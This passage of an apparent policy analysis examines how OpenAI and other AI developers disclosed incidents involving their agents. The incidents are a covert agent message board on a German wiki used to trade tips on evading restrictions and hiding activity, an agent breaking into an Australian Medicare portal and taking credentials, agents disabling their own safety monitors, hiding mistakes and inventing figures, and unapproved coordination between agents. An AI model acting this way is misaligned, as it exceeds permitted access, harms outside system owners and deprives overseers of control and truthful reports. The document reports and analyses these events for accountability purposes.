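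AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. The institute published its findings on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. It took seven days to disclose the incident, one day longer than Anthropic and OpenAI each took to disclose the break-ins in Irregular's tests.

AISI was no faster than those two companies, but it published more than Irregular did. It named the models, counted their actions, gave the date of detection and released a technical report. It also identified faults in its own work, including instructions that in some runs led the agent to wrongly believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted limits. Before publishing, it worked with GitHub, where much of the activity took place, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify users the agents had contacted.

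The institute was slower to tell OpenAI, which heard on 3 August, six days after the alert and a day before publication. An earlier warning might have helped OpenAI check whether the same model had behaved similarly in other tests.

AISI had less to lose from publicity than the companies did, since it sells no models and its job is to find dangerous behaviour. It would also have struggled to keep the incident secret, because a software project's volunteer maintainer had already caught and rejected an agent's malicious code on a public site.

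The time needed to investigate is unlikely to explain Google's much longer delay. AISI reviewed 122 runs and published within a week, and Anthropic did the same with more than 141,000, though it missed one incident. Google said that it had seen no need for an announcement, and did not say that it had needed more time.

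## The German wiki and the Australian government sites: incidents OpenAI reported late

Anthropic searched its old test records in July 2026 to see whether its models had done anything like the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI did a much larger search and found that one of its agents had got into an Australian government website in June. By late August, OpenAI officials also knew that its agents had taken over parts of a German wiki in the spring. OpenAI said nothing publicly about the wiki until Reuters reported it, and it took about a month to tell the Australian government about the June incident.

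OpenAI decided that the wiki activity was not the kind of event it needed to announce. It accepted that the Australian government should know about the website, but reported it late and through a poor channel. A broader definition of a reportable incident could have led OpenAI to disclose the wiki activity sooner, while a reporting deadline would have helped more in the Australian case.

### The review of earlier runs

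After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began its review to find other organisations that its models had affected during training and evaluation, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports in a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Nobody could read that many records, so OpenAI must have relied mainly on automated searches, as Anthropic did.

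Such a review can uncover an event months after it happened. OpenAI says it did not know in June what its agents had done in Australia, so it had nothing to disclose until August. It then had to work out whose system an agent had used, whether the agent had got past a security control or only downloaded a public page, and whether the owner already knew. This takes time, and by California's count OpenAI had more than 80 losses of control to review.

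OpenAI deserves some credit for looking through its old records, since a company that never looked would have avoided these decisions. But once OpenAI had recorded a finding, it could no longer say that it did not know. The Australian documents give a date by which OpenAI had recorded the access to the government sites. The company did not say when it found out about the wiki incident.

### 15,000 edits to a quiet website

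DseWiki is a largely dormant German wiki for programmers. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using parts of it as a message board, where they exchanged advice on completing technical tasks, evading OpenAI's restrictions and concealing their activity. They made more than 15,000 edits, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. A moderator began removing pages in June, and the agents created backups so they could continue.

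Two outside researchers discovered the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher and former trader. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the edits as undetected until then. The moderator had evidently noticed the unwanted pages but may not have known what was writing them.

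The researchers had to use public evidence to identify who was responsible. About half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, and server logs showed that much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum* adds that the agents were working on the kind of problems AI companies typically use to test their models.

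None of this was conclusive, since a prankster could have chosen the usernames and Azure has many other customers. The researchers also pointed to OpenAI employees' visits to the wiki after the activity, which suggest that someone at the company was already looking into it. The dates of those visits could help show when OpenAI found out. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

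### OpenAI's reasons for keeping quiet

Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks. They kept it quiet while executives dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to the researchers' report because Reuters and the researchers had declined to share a copy. That was a fair answer about the report, but OpenAI could have described what it already knew about its own agents without seeing a copy.

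OpenAI argued that the activity was not a security incident. The agents may not have needed to break into the wiki, because outsiders can edit a communal site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this, citing its own analysis.

OpenAI's controls may have failed even if the agents didn't break into anything. Von Arx told Reuters she doubted that the agents were supposed to be writing on the open internet or coordinating with each other. The written rules for the test environment in May would show whether she was right. If they barred agents from posting online, OpenAI had lost control of the agents, even if the wiki allowed the posts.

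The label also affected how soon outsiders would hear, because OpenAI usually collates misalignment findings before publishing them. That might be reasonable for a curious laboratory result, but volunteers were clearing up after these agents in June, and OpenAI could have explained to them what had happened once it learned of the wiki. It is unclear whether OpenAI contacted the volunteers before Reuters published.

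In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI described the wiki activity as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). The activity did resemble the Hugging Face incident, during which agents had used an OpenAI file-sharing service as a message board to discuss how to cheat on a test.

But on its own, the Hugging Face attack could have been the product of one badly designed test. The wiki showed that OpenAI's agents had been coordinating in a similar way about two months earlier, on a public site. That would have mattered to anyone judging how likely such an attack was to happen again.

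It would also have helped people who read OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, published on 26 August. If officials had known about the wiki for at least two weeks when Reuters published, they knew before the technical report came out. OpenAI said that the German activity was unrelated to the attack and would not have belonged in a report about it. The events may well have had separate causes, but OpenAI could have mentioned in August that it was still examining another case in which agents had coordinated.

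OpenAI also said that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment. It conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a reporting framework, which it published later that month. The lack of a standard helps explain why staff might disagree about the wiki, but it explains OpenAI's silence less well, because the company had announced its part in the Hugging Face attack without such a standard.

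### What OpenAI told officials

OpenAI reported the wiki to at least one authority, the European Commission, which confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report but would not say when. If OpenAI sent the report in August, it thought the event important enough to tell a regulator while it was telling the public nothing. The news story may have prompted the report if OpenAI sent it after 4 September.

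If OpenAI sent a report, it might have done so as a precaution rather than because it considered the wiki a serious incident under EU law. Unwanted edits to a dormant wiki do not clearly meet the AI Act's definition. Nolan writes only that the Act may have required disclosure.

In the United States, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. An open refusal differs from a false answer because the lawmakers knew they had not received the information. But if OpenAI already knew about the wiki, it passed up a direct request to disclose it. The date of the refusal would help show whether OpenAI knew by then.

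Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. The answer depends on the same dates, and on whether the people handling the letter from Congress knew what the people investigating the wiki had found. In a large company they might not have known, though someone should have asked the investigators before the company replied.

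### The employees' allegation

Some OpenAI employees wanted to investigate the wiki closely but met resistance inside the company, including from its lawyers, according to the Reuters report cited by Engadget. Nolan writes that unnamed employees also told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and later denied that company lawyers had pressured the employees.

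These denials concern only the lawyers, so they do not settle whether executives asked employees to stay silent or whether anyone else blocked a wider inquiry. It is also unclear how much the unnamed employees saw for themselves. California later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI discouraged employees from raising safety concerns. That allegation appears to support the unnamed employees' account, but it could be based on information from the same people.

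Both sides might be describing the same conversations. A lawyer may ask engineers not to write freely about an incident because their messages could end up in court. The lawyer may regard this as ordinary caution, while the engineers hear an instruction to drop the matter. The best evidence would be the messages themselves and a record of who asked for a wider inquiry, who refused, and what work continued afterwards.

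### RubyGems

OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion at RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language, only after third parties had reported it. An intrusion is harder to dismiss as mere misalignment because the service's operators have to find out what the intruder reached and whether users need a warning.

OpenAI may have acknowledged the intrusion late because its review had not yet examined the relevant runs, so the delay alone does not show that the company chose to conceal it. Knowing when the review first flagged RubyGems would distinguish a slow search from a decision to stay silent. A dated message to the service's maintainers would show whether they were told before the public was.

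### What the models reached in Australia

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, expecting it to use published statistics. The model had difficulty finding the figure and, early on 19 June Australian time, got into a non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

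The review also found activity at three other public bodies. The table gives OpenAI's account, as relayed by IT-Online.

| Body | What the models reached or did | What they did not access |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Individual patient or client records |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Obtained settings, operational logs and website metadata through a public crime-mapping tool | Individuals' crime records |
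| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and aggregate survey statistics | Individual medical records or identifiable survey responses |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved aggregate statistics that appear to have been public, and failed to get past access controls | Individual medical records |

These events differ in seriousness. The Services Australia access was an intrusion. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed, and OpenAI reported no compromise of the system. OpenAI said it was unclear whether the Victorian information should have been accessible, because that depended on the health agency's policies. The exposed key was still worth reporting to the department so that it could replace the key.

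The government's account matches OpenAI's on personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that none was believed to have been accessed, but that investigations were continuing, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The government said the agent had accessed public and non-public files at Services Australia and written files to an internal server. At that stage, it said the other three bodies may have been affected.

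TechRadar also reports a government claim that the Medicare system itself was not compromised. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later statement that its model ran commands there and retrieved credentials. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese claims that the available evidence showed no "broader compromise" of the network. That is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, because the model could have reached one server without moving further into the network.

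OpenAI and the government both had reasons to prefer a mild account, because OpenAI's model had got into the government's systems and those systems had failed to detect it. Complete server logs from June would be a check on both, particularly if they recorded which files the model opened and how much data left the server.

OpenAI's first list was also incomplete. The company later added the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. A model researching wildfires had obtained details about a database there that the service did not intend to make public.

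### The month before the email

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September. Australian politicians and news reports gave the delay as 84 days, counting from the access itself. That figure uses the US date of the access, 18 June, and the Australian date of the email. With Australian dates for both, the delay was 83 days.

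OpenAI wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI has since accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Services Australia would have needed very few details to begin checking its own server.

The email OpenAI finally sent was only five paragraphs long. In it, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its post of 28 September it said the model had retrieved some. Unless OpenAI corrected the email privately, Services Australia had the wrong information for up to 18 days about whether it needed to replace the credentials. An earlier notice might have contained the same mistake, but the agency would have had about four more weeks to find it.

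The delay also left Services Australia unaware of a flaw in its website. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, more than a month after OpenAI had documented the incident. Coordinated disclosure would have delayed only publication, but OpenAI delayed the private report even though it knew that at least one intruder, its own model, had already used the flaw.

Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, later said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports the claim without giving its basis. Even if the true figure is a few days, another intruder would have had plenty of time to find and use the flaw while OpenAI prepared its account.

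OpenAI sent the email to an inbox that Services Australia provides for the public to report security problems. Much as an outside researcher would, the company described a "security vulnerability" and recommended that the agency investigate it. It also explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read internal files and create a test file, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But OpenAI was reporting an intrusion, and it should have made sure that someone senior received the email.

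OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week earlier. According to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny, Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. Altman may not have known about it, which would mean the company's security team had failed for about three weeks to tell him that a model had got into a government system. OpenAI was also involved in building a large data centre near Sydney, so its staff should have been able to find a suitable official to call.

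The government also lost time. Services Australia checks the inbox once a day, and its staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-intelligence agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for more details on 22 September.

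Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, and OpenAI confirmed it in a statement. The announcement came 43 days after the date by which OpenAI had documented the incident. OpenAI was responsible for the first 29 days of the delay, before the government knew.

The last two weeks are easier to defend. Information Age reports that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The website may also still have been vulnerable, which would have given OpenAI a reason to let the government finish repairs before either spoke publicly.

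OpenAI could still justify waiting for part of the month before the email if its records showed that it lacked essential facts. The document from 12 August should show whether the company already knew which website was involved and how the model had got in. Drafts of the email would show what it learned afterwards. If OpenAI had the main facts in August and spent the following weeks revising the email, the investigation does not excuse the delay.

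### US government sites

By 25 September, OpenAI had also disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. Hours later, the company paused training of its latest models. The probing does not necessarily mean that the agents got into the sites.

The timing suggests that Australia's announcement may have encouraged OpenAI to disclose the activity involving US agencies, but OpenAI's review could also have reached those records that week. The dates when OpenAI discovered the activity and notified each agency would help show which explanation is right. If the agencies had known for weeks, OpenAI was late only in telling the public, but if they learned from OpenAI's announcement, it had repeated the mistake it made in Australia. The agencies' logs would also show whether the agents got past any controls, which affects how urgently OpenAI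 needed to warn the agencies.

### The apology and Australia's response

OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The hearing was before the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

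OpenAI said it had blocked live internet access in the research environments involved, so that models would work from saved copies of web pages. It had also added network restrictions, expanded its monitoring, and paused training and evaluation involving software tools for its most capable models. The company claimed its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare access and alerted staff to review it urgently. An outside evaluator could test this claim by running the June records through the new system.

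OpenAI took almost two months to find the Medicare access, so faster detection would help. But it had found the access by 12 August and still waited 29 days to send a notice. The technical changes do not set a deadline for warning an affected organisation or specify which official to tell first. OpenAI did offer to work with Australia on how developers and governments disclose such incidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí*, a Czech trade report. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).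 The recommendations were public, but the government did not release the review's findings.

OpenAI may face no penalty for the access itself, which Head Topics reports broke no current Australian law. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because, they said, nobody had formally reported a crime, so the legal question remains largely untested. The government plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose penalties, and companies that report promptly are expected to receive some protection from them.

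The length of the reporting period is undecided. The recommendation covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents caused by agents, so a similar rule could have applied to what happened on the wiki, even if OpenAI was right that this was not a security incident. But a report to a regulator would not necessarily reach a volunteer moderator, so the rule would also need to specify when a company must warn the people whose website its agents have used.

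## The disclosure rules companies set for themselves

OpenAI published its own rules for reporting misalignment incidents on 16 September 2026, two days before California's governor ordered a review of SB 53. It had promised them on 5 September in its statement about the German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026).

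The rules fill a gap in OpenAI's procedures, which had set no publication deadline for research findings. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company had handled the Hugging Face attack as a conventional security incident but regarded the wiki activity as more like a research finding.

### From a flagged case to a published report

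Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected misalignment incident. The company's senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, The Indian Express reports. Investigators consider what happened, what they still don't know, whether the incident affected anyone outside OpenAI and whether to publish it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Employees who think an incident should be public can appeal to senior leadership if the reviewers decide not to publish it.

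OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the California attorney general, and prohibits retaliation. Since April 2024, they have also been able to raise concerns anonymously through an internal hotline. These channels could bring a rejected case to a regulator's attention but would not necessarily make it public.

OpenAI's framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development to public use. Hürriyet Daily News reports that an incident can qualify without causing harm or forming part of a wider pattern. The framework is much broader than SB 53, which covers most incidents only if they cause injury or catastrophic harm. The lake file qualifies under OpenAI's rules even though it harmed nobody.

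OpenAI does not promise to publish every unusual output, so its reviewers have to choose. According to Financial Express, OpenAI considers a case useful if it could alert other developers to a problem they might soon face, reveal a weak safeguard or challenge an assumption about how models behave. This suggests that reviewers should give such cases priority. OpenAI also says it favours transparency when unsure how significant an incident is. The current criteria leave a lot to the reviewers' judgement, so OpenAI plans to develop more objective ones with other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

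Each report will describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and how far it investigated. It will also give the company's interpretation, the questions it can't yet answer and the measures it is taking. OpenAI will publish a report even if it has not fully explained or corrected the behaviour. The contents listed by Financial Express do not include when OpenAI warned anyone affected, although that date was central to the dispute with Australia.

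### When the clock starts

OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, have no fixed timetable.

Neither Fried and Sabin nor Gulf News reports when the six or 12 days begin. The count could start when OpenAI detects the behaviour, when an employee flags it or when reviewers assign it to a track. Suppose a monitoring program detects the behaviour on a Monday, an engineer flags it two weeks later and reviewers take another week to classify it as ready for disclosure. The six-day target would expire eight calendar days after detection if the count started at detection, but 29 calendar days after detection if it started at classification. The EU's code of practice avoids much of this ambiguity by counting from when a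 company becomes aware.

Security and legal obligations can delay a report, and OpenAI has not promised an initial notice in every such case. Reviewers can also remove the deadline simply by assigning a case to the larger-investigation track.

OpenAI has a good reason to take longer over cases involving third parties, since the owner of an affected system may need time to repair it before the public learns of the problem. But that owner also needs a private warning as soon as possible. The larger investigation can include notifying third parties, but neither account mentions a deadline. The framework therefore sets its shortest targets for incidents that may affect only OpenAI, and it sets no target for those that may put others at risk.

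### The six reports of September

OpenAI published six reports with the framework. Financial Express gives the date on which it discovered each case, from which the disclosure lags follow.

| Behaviour | Discovered in 2026 | Days until publication |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model added instructions to its own task summaries to disregard its normal constraints | 9 August | 38 |
| Models in training left themselves instructions to hide mistakes from users | 9 July | 69 |
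| A model used an exposed key without permission and later invented the figures it could not find | 25 May | 114 |
| Models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user | 25 May | 114 |
| Models used an internal software store to exchange messages between separate training samples | 25 May | 114 |
| Agents shared their work through public websites, although the task called for local files only | 16 April | 153 |

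OpenAI had not yet set these targets, so it could not have missed them. But even the most recent case took much longer than the 12 business days the new rules would allow for a minor investigation. It was discovered on 9 August, so the deadline would have been 25 August.

OpenAI said it had observed the behaviour in the previous six months, while CNA reports that the earliest case dated from October 2025. Both can be right, because OpenAI did not find the October and January uploads until May.

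OpenAI discovered the message exchange 47 days before its agents attacked Hugging Face and used a similar message board. If the company had published within 12 business days, other developers could have read about the behaviour by 10 June, a month before the attack. The German wiki's moderator, who began deleting the agents' pages in June, might also have recognised what was writing them. Publishing would not have secured OpenAI's own test environment, since its staff already knew about the behaviour.

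OpenAI said that the six reports did not cover every case it knew about or reflect the full range or severity of incidents the framework covers. It also warned readers not to infer from them how often its models misbehave. It left out the Medicare intrusion in Australia, which was defensible because Services Australia had only just confirmed the flaw and may not have repaired it.

Outsiders made another episode public. On the day OpenAI published the framework, Reuters reported that the company's agents had targeted two Hugging Face accounts in mid-May, almost two months before the main attack. According to Financial Express, Reuters got this account from two researchers who had reviewed the activity. This was either another late disclosure or something OpenAI's own review had missed, depending on when the company learned of the May activity.

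### The German wiki under the new rules

The wiki activity would clearly fall within the framework, because the agents coordinated without approval and exchanged advice on evading OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI could no longer exclude the case by arguing that it was not a security incident, since the framework also covers behaviour that falls short of a security breach.

That still would not guarantee publication. The reviewers decide whether a qualifying incident warrants disclosure, and they could accept OpenAI's other argument, that the activity resembled behaviour it had already reported. But OpenAI says it will lean towards transparency when uncertain, and an incident does not have to reveal a wider pattern to be disclosed. Reviewers who followed those principles should have published the incident.

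The deadline depends on the track and on when OpenAI learned of the activity. Reuters reported on 4 September that officials had known for weeks. If they learned exactly two weeks earlier, on 21 August, and the deadline ran from that day, OpenAI would have had to publish by 31 August under the six-day target, before the Reuters report. For a minor investigation, it would have had until 9 September, after the report, allowing for the Labor Day holiday.

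More probably, the case would have had no deadline. The wiki belonged to someone else and the activity involved thousands of edits, so reviewers could easily have chosen the larger-investigation track. CNA reports that OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have belonged on that track. Staff who wanted to disclose the wiki activity would have had a much stronger argument under the framework, but OpenAI could have followed the framework and still said nothing before Reuters published.

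### October's disclosure

On 20 October OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened internal systems for detecting misbehaviour (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). The incidents happened on 3 and 6 October, and OpenAI detected each the same day (Mynavi News, *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除*, 2026).

OpenAI published 12 business days after the earlier incident and ten after the later one, or 11 and nine if it observed the Columbus Day holiday. It met its target if both cases needed a minor investigation, but missed it if they were ready for disclosure and the clock started at detection. Neither news report gives the track. OpenAI could make clear whether it met the target by stating the track and its starting date in each report.

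OpenAI disclosed the two incidents within 17 calendar days, compared with 38 for the fastest of the September reports. It also kept its promise to publish before it fully understood the behaviour, saying that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" and was still assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

But this was a fairly easy test of the framework. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI detected both incidents immediately and listed no affected outside parties. OpenAI did not have to wait for another company to repair anything. It also acknowledged several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off. The news reports give no dates for these cases, so nobody can check them against the targets.

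The Medicare intrusion, which was not yet public when OpenAI published the framework, was a harder test. Because the intrusion involved a third party, OpenAI probably had no publication target for it.

### What other companies have promised

OpenAI claimed that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web disputes this, pointing out that OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice. The objection is only partly right, because the code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators but gave OpenAI little guidance on whether to tell the public about agents that write on a wiki.

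Anthropic and Google also signed the full code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek was not on the list of signatories that the European Commission published that August. The law behind the code applies to companies whether or not they sign, but signatories accept the code's specific deadlines.

OpenAI also has a document for its legal reporting duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It describes an incident response plan in which the company assesses an event, rates its severity and investigates. Staff then check whether any law requires a report and whether other outreach is "advisable". If a report is due, OpenAI sends it to the authorities by the legal deadline. The plan includes a call from a regulator or journalist as one way OpenAI might discover an incident, which is realistic given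 how it learned about Hugging Face.

The table compares these commitments. "Not established" means the company's own policies may contain a promise that has not been checked.

| Company | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misalignment framework | A misalignment incident that reviewers decide to disclose | The public | Six or 12 business days, or none for larger investigations | None reported |
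| OpenAI, governance framework | An incident that the law requires it to report, or other outreach it considers advisable | Authorities, and possibly others | The legal deadline | Regulators, for reportable incidents |
| Anthropic | A serious incident under the EU code | EU AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |
| Google | A serious incident under the EU code | EU AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |
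| xAI | A serious incident under the EU code | EU AI Office | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | EU AI Office |
| Meta | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| DeepSeek | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The EU code does not require its signatories to tell the public about incidents. Anthropic and Google both signed it, so it does not explain why Anthropic disclosed the break-ins from Irregular's tests weeks before Google did. The difference might come from each company's own policies or from decisions its managers made at the time.

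OpenAI's criteria would have undermined Google's reasons for not disclosing Gemini's break-ins. The criteria do not require damage, and the break-ins look like unauthorised actions even if the model then stopped. Under OpenAI's rules, Google could still have put the case on the larger-investigation track, which has no deadline. A common standard would therefore need both a broad definition of a reportable incident and a time limit for third-party cases.

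### The case for voluntary rules

A company can write its own rules much faster than a legislature can amend a law. OpenAI produced its framework 11 days after promising it. California's experts released their recommended changes to SB 53 two months later, before legislators could introduce a bill. A company can also revise its rules quickly if models misbehave in a way nobody anticipated.

Voluntary rules can also cover harmless events that would be hard to define in law. None of the six September cases caused known injury, and they probably did not increase catastrophic risk, which SB 53 requires before a company must report a deceptive model. Other developers could still learn from them. If a law required a report of every such event, companies might spend more time arguing over definitions than explaining what their models did.

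OpenAI also publishes its reports, whereas outside researchers may never see reports that go only to governments. A voluntary report does not replace a report to a regulator, who can demand records that the company would rather not publish. But a public report lets far more people examine the company's explanation and look for the same fault in their own systems.

### Rules that the company can change

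The main objection is that OpenAI decides how significant its own incidents are. Its employees flag a case, its safety staff assess it, and its senior leaders hear any appeal. Those leaders may have to choose between an overruled employee's view and the company's reputation. In 2023, OpenAI's executives judged that the theft from the internal forum concerned nobody outside the company, and some employees disagreed. The new framework would give such employees a formal process, but executives would still make the final decision.

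The time targets may make this problem worse. A manager whose team is about to miss a deadline has a reason to call the case complex and move it to the larger-investigation track. The move may often be honest, since incidents do turn out to be more complicated than they first appeared. OpenAI could make misuse of that track easier to detect by publishing how many cases are on each track, how old the oldest is and how many have moved between tracks.

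Even those figures would not show whether the reviewers had wrongly rejected a case. An outside evaluator could examine a sample of rejected cases under a confidentiality agreement and publish its findings. OpenAI already has experience with outside review from METR's Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI can also change these rules by lengthening the targets, narrowing the criteria or ending the reports, and would probably face criticism but no specific penalty. Its governance framework is more binding, because OpenAI designates it as the safety framework required by California's SB 53. Under that law, large developers must follow their frameworks and publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework.

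The misalignment rules are in a separate document, so those obligations probably do not apply to them. OpenAI could move its six- and 12-day targets into the governance framework, which would give California a basis for enforcing them. It could also add a deadline for warning affected third parties. These changes would make OpenAI more cautious about what it promised, but outsiders would have more reason to rely on the promises it still made.

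## What a company gains and risks by staying silent

A company with no enforceable duty to disclose an incident can weigh the consequences of announcing it against those of staying silent. An announcement immediately brings bad press, lost customers and perhaps lawsuits. Silence may have no consequences, but if the incident comes out later, the company has to explain the incident and why it didn't disclose it.

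### A simple model

Let D be the cost of disclosing now, L the cost if the company stays silent and the incident comes out anyway, and p the probability that it does. The expected cost of silence is p × L, so a company that considers only its own costs stays silent when p × L < D, or p < D/L.

Suppose D is $10 million and L is $30 million, so the threshold is one third. If managers see a one-in-four chance of exposure, silence has an expected cost of $7.5 million, which is $2.5 million less than the cost of disclosure. At even odds, the expected cost of silence rises to $15 million, and disclosure costs less.

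Now suppose the law adds a $20 million penalty for late disclosure. The company pays it only if the incident comes out, so L rises to $50 million, D stays the same, and the threshold falls to one fifth. At a one-in-four chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence is now $12.5 million, which is more than D, so the company discloses.

A penalty of that size gives companies little reason to disclose incidents that outsiders are very unlikely to discover. If p is 5%, L would have to exceed $200 million before silence cost more than disclosure.

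The model fits some of the earlier cases. Fireworks AI's customers had their own evidence of its intrusions, so p was close to 1. When a hacker copied details from OpenAI's internal forum in 2023, only the hacker and people at OpenAI knew, and executives may have thought p was low. The model doesn't explain as well why OpenAI announced that spring that customers' payment details had leaked, since few users would have noticed.

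### What the model leaves out

The company's calculation leaves out harm to other people. Suppose p is 10%, so silence costs the company an expected $3 million, which is $7 million less than disclosure. If its customers lose $15 million because nobody told them to change their passwords, the combined loss is $18 million, compared with $10 million if the company had disclosed the breach.

The model also treats each incident separately. A company might have five secret incidents, each with an independent 20% chance of coming out. Considered alone, each looks cheaper to keep secret, at an expected cost of $6 million compared with $10 million for announcing it. But the chance that at least one comes out is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If any exposure leads investigators to the rest, silence about all five has an expected cost of about $101 million, compared with $50 million for announcing them all.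 One exposure won't always reveal every other incident, but the Hugging Face attack did lead lawmakers and state investigators to ask OpenAI what else had happened.

Employees affect both p and L. The public learned of the 2023 theft because two people talked to a newspaper. A decision is more likely to leak if many employees think it is wrong, and some may leave even if nothing leaks. A company can try to prevent leaks by pressing staff to keep quiet, but if they talk anyway, the pressure becomes part of the scandal.

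Companies also make many of these decisions without weighing the gains and risks. Engineers know what happened and lawyers know which duties apply, but nobody may have combined what they know. OpenAI's executives were still dealing with Hugging Face when the German wiki activity needed a decision. A larger penalty has little effect when nobody has consciously made a decision. A fixed deadline may help more, because someone has to decide before it passes.

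### What share prices show

Share prices give a rough measure of D and L for listed companies. Amir, Levi and Livne studied 276 attacks between 2010 and 2015 on 156 companies listed in the United States (*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, 2018). They combined two incident databases and checked the dates against news reports and company filings.

The study counted an attack as disclosed if the company announced it before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. It counted an attack as withheld if an outsider discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days. In a further 86 cases, the company responded to the discovery by saying the attack was immaterial, or ignored the reports. The table compares the first two groups, with share price changes adjusted for overall market movement.

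| | Disclosed (143 attacks) | Withheld (47 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price change within three trading days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Average price change within a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Severity on a scale of 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |
| Company's estimate of damage, as a share of its market value | 0.62% (19 attacks) | 1.81% (13 attacks) |
| Average number of analysts following the company | 14.1 | 9.9 |

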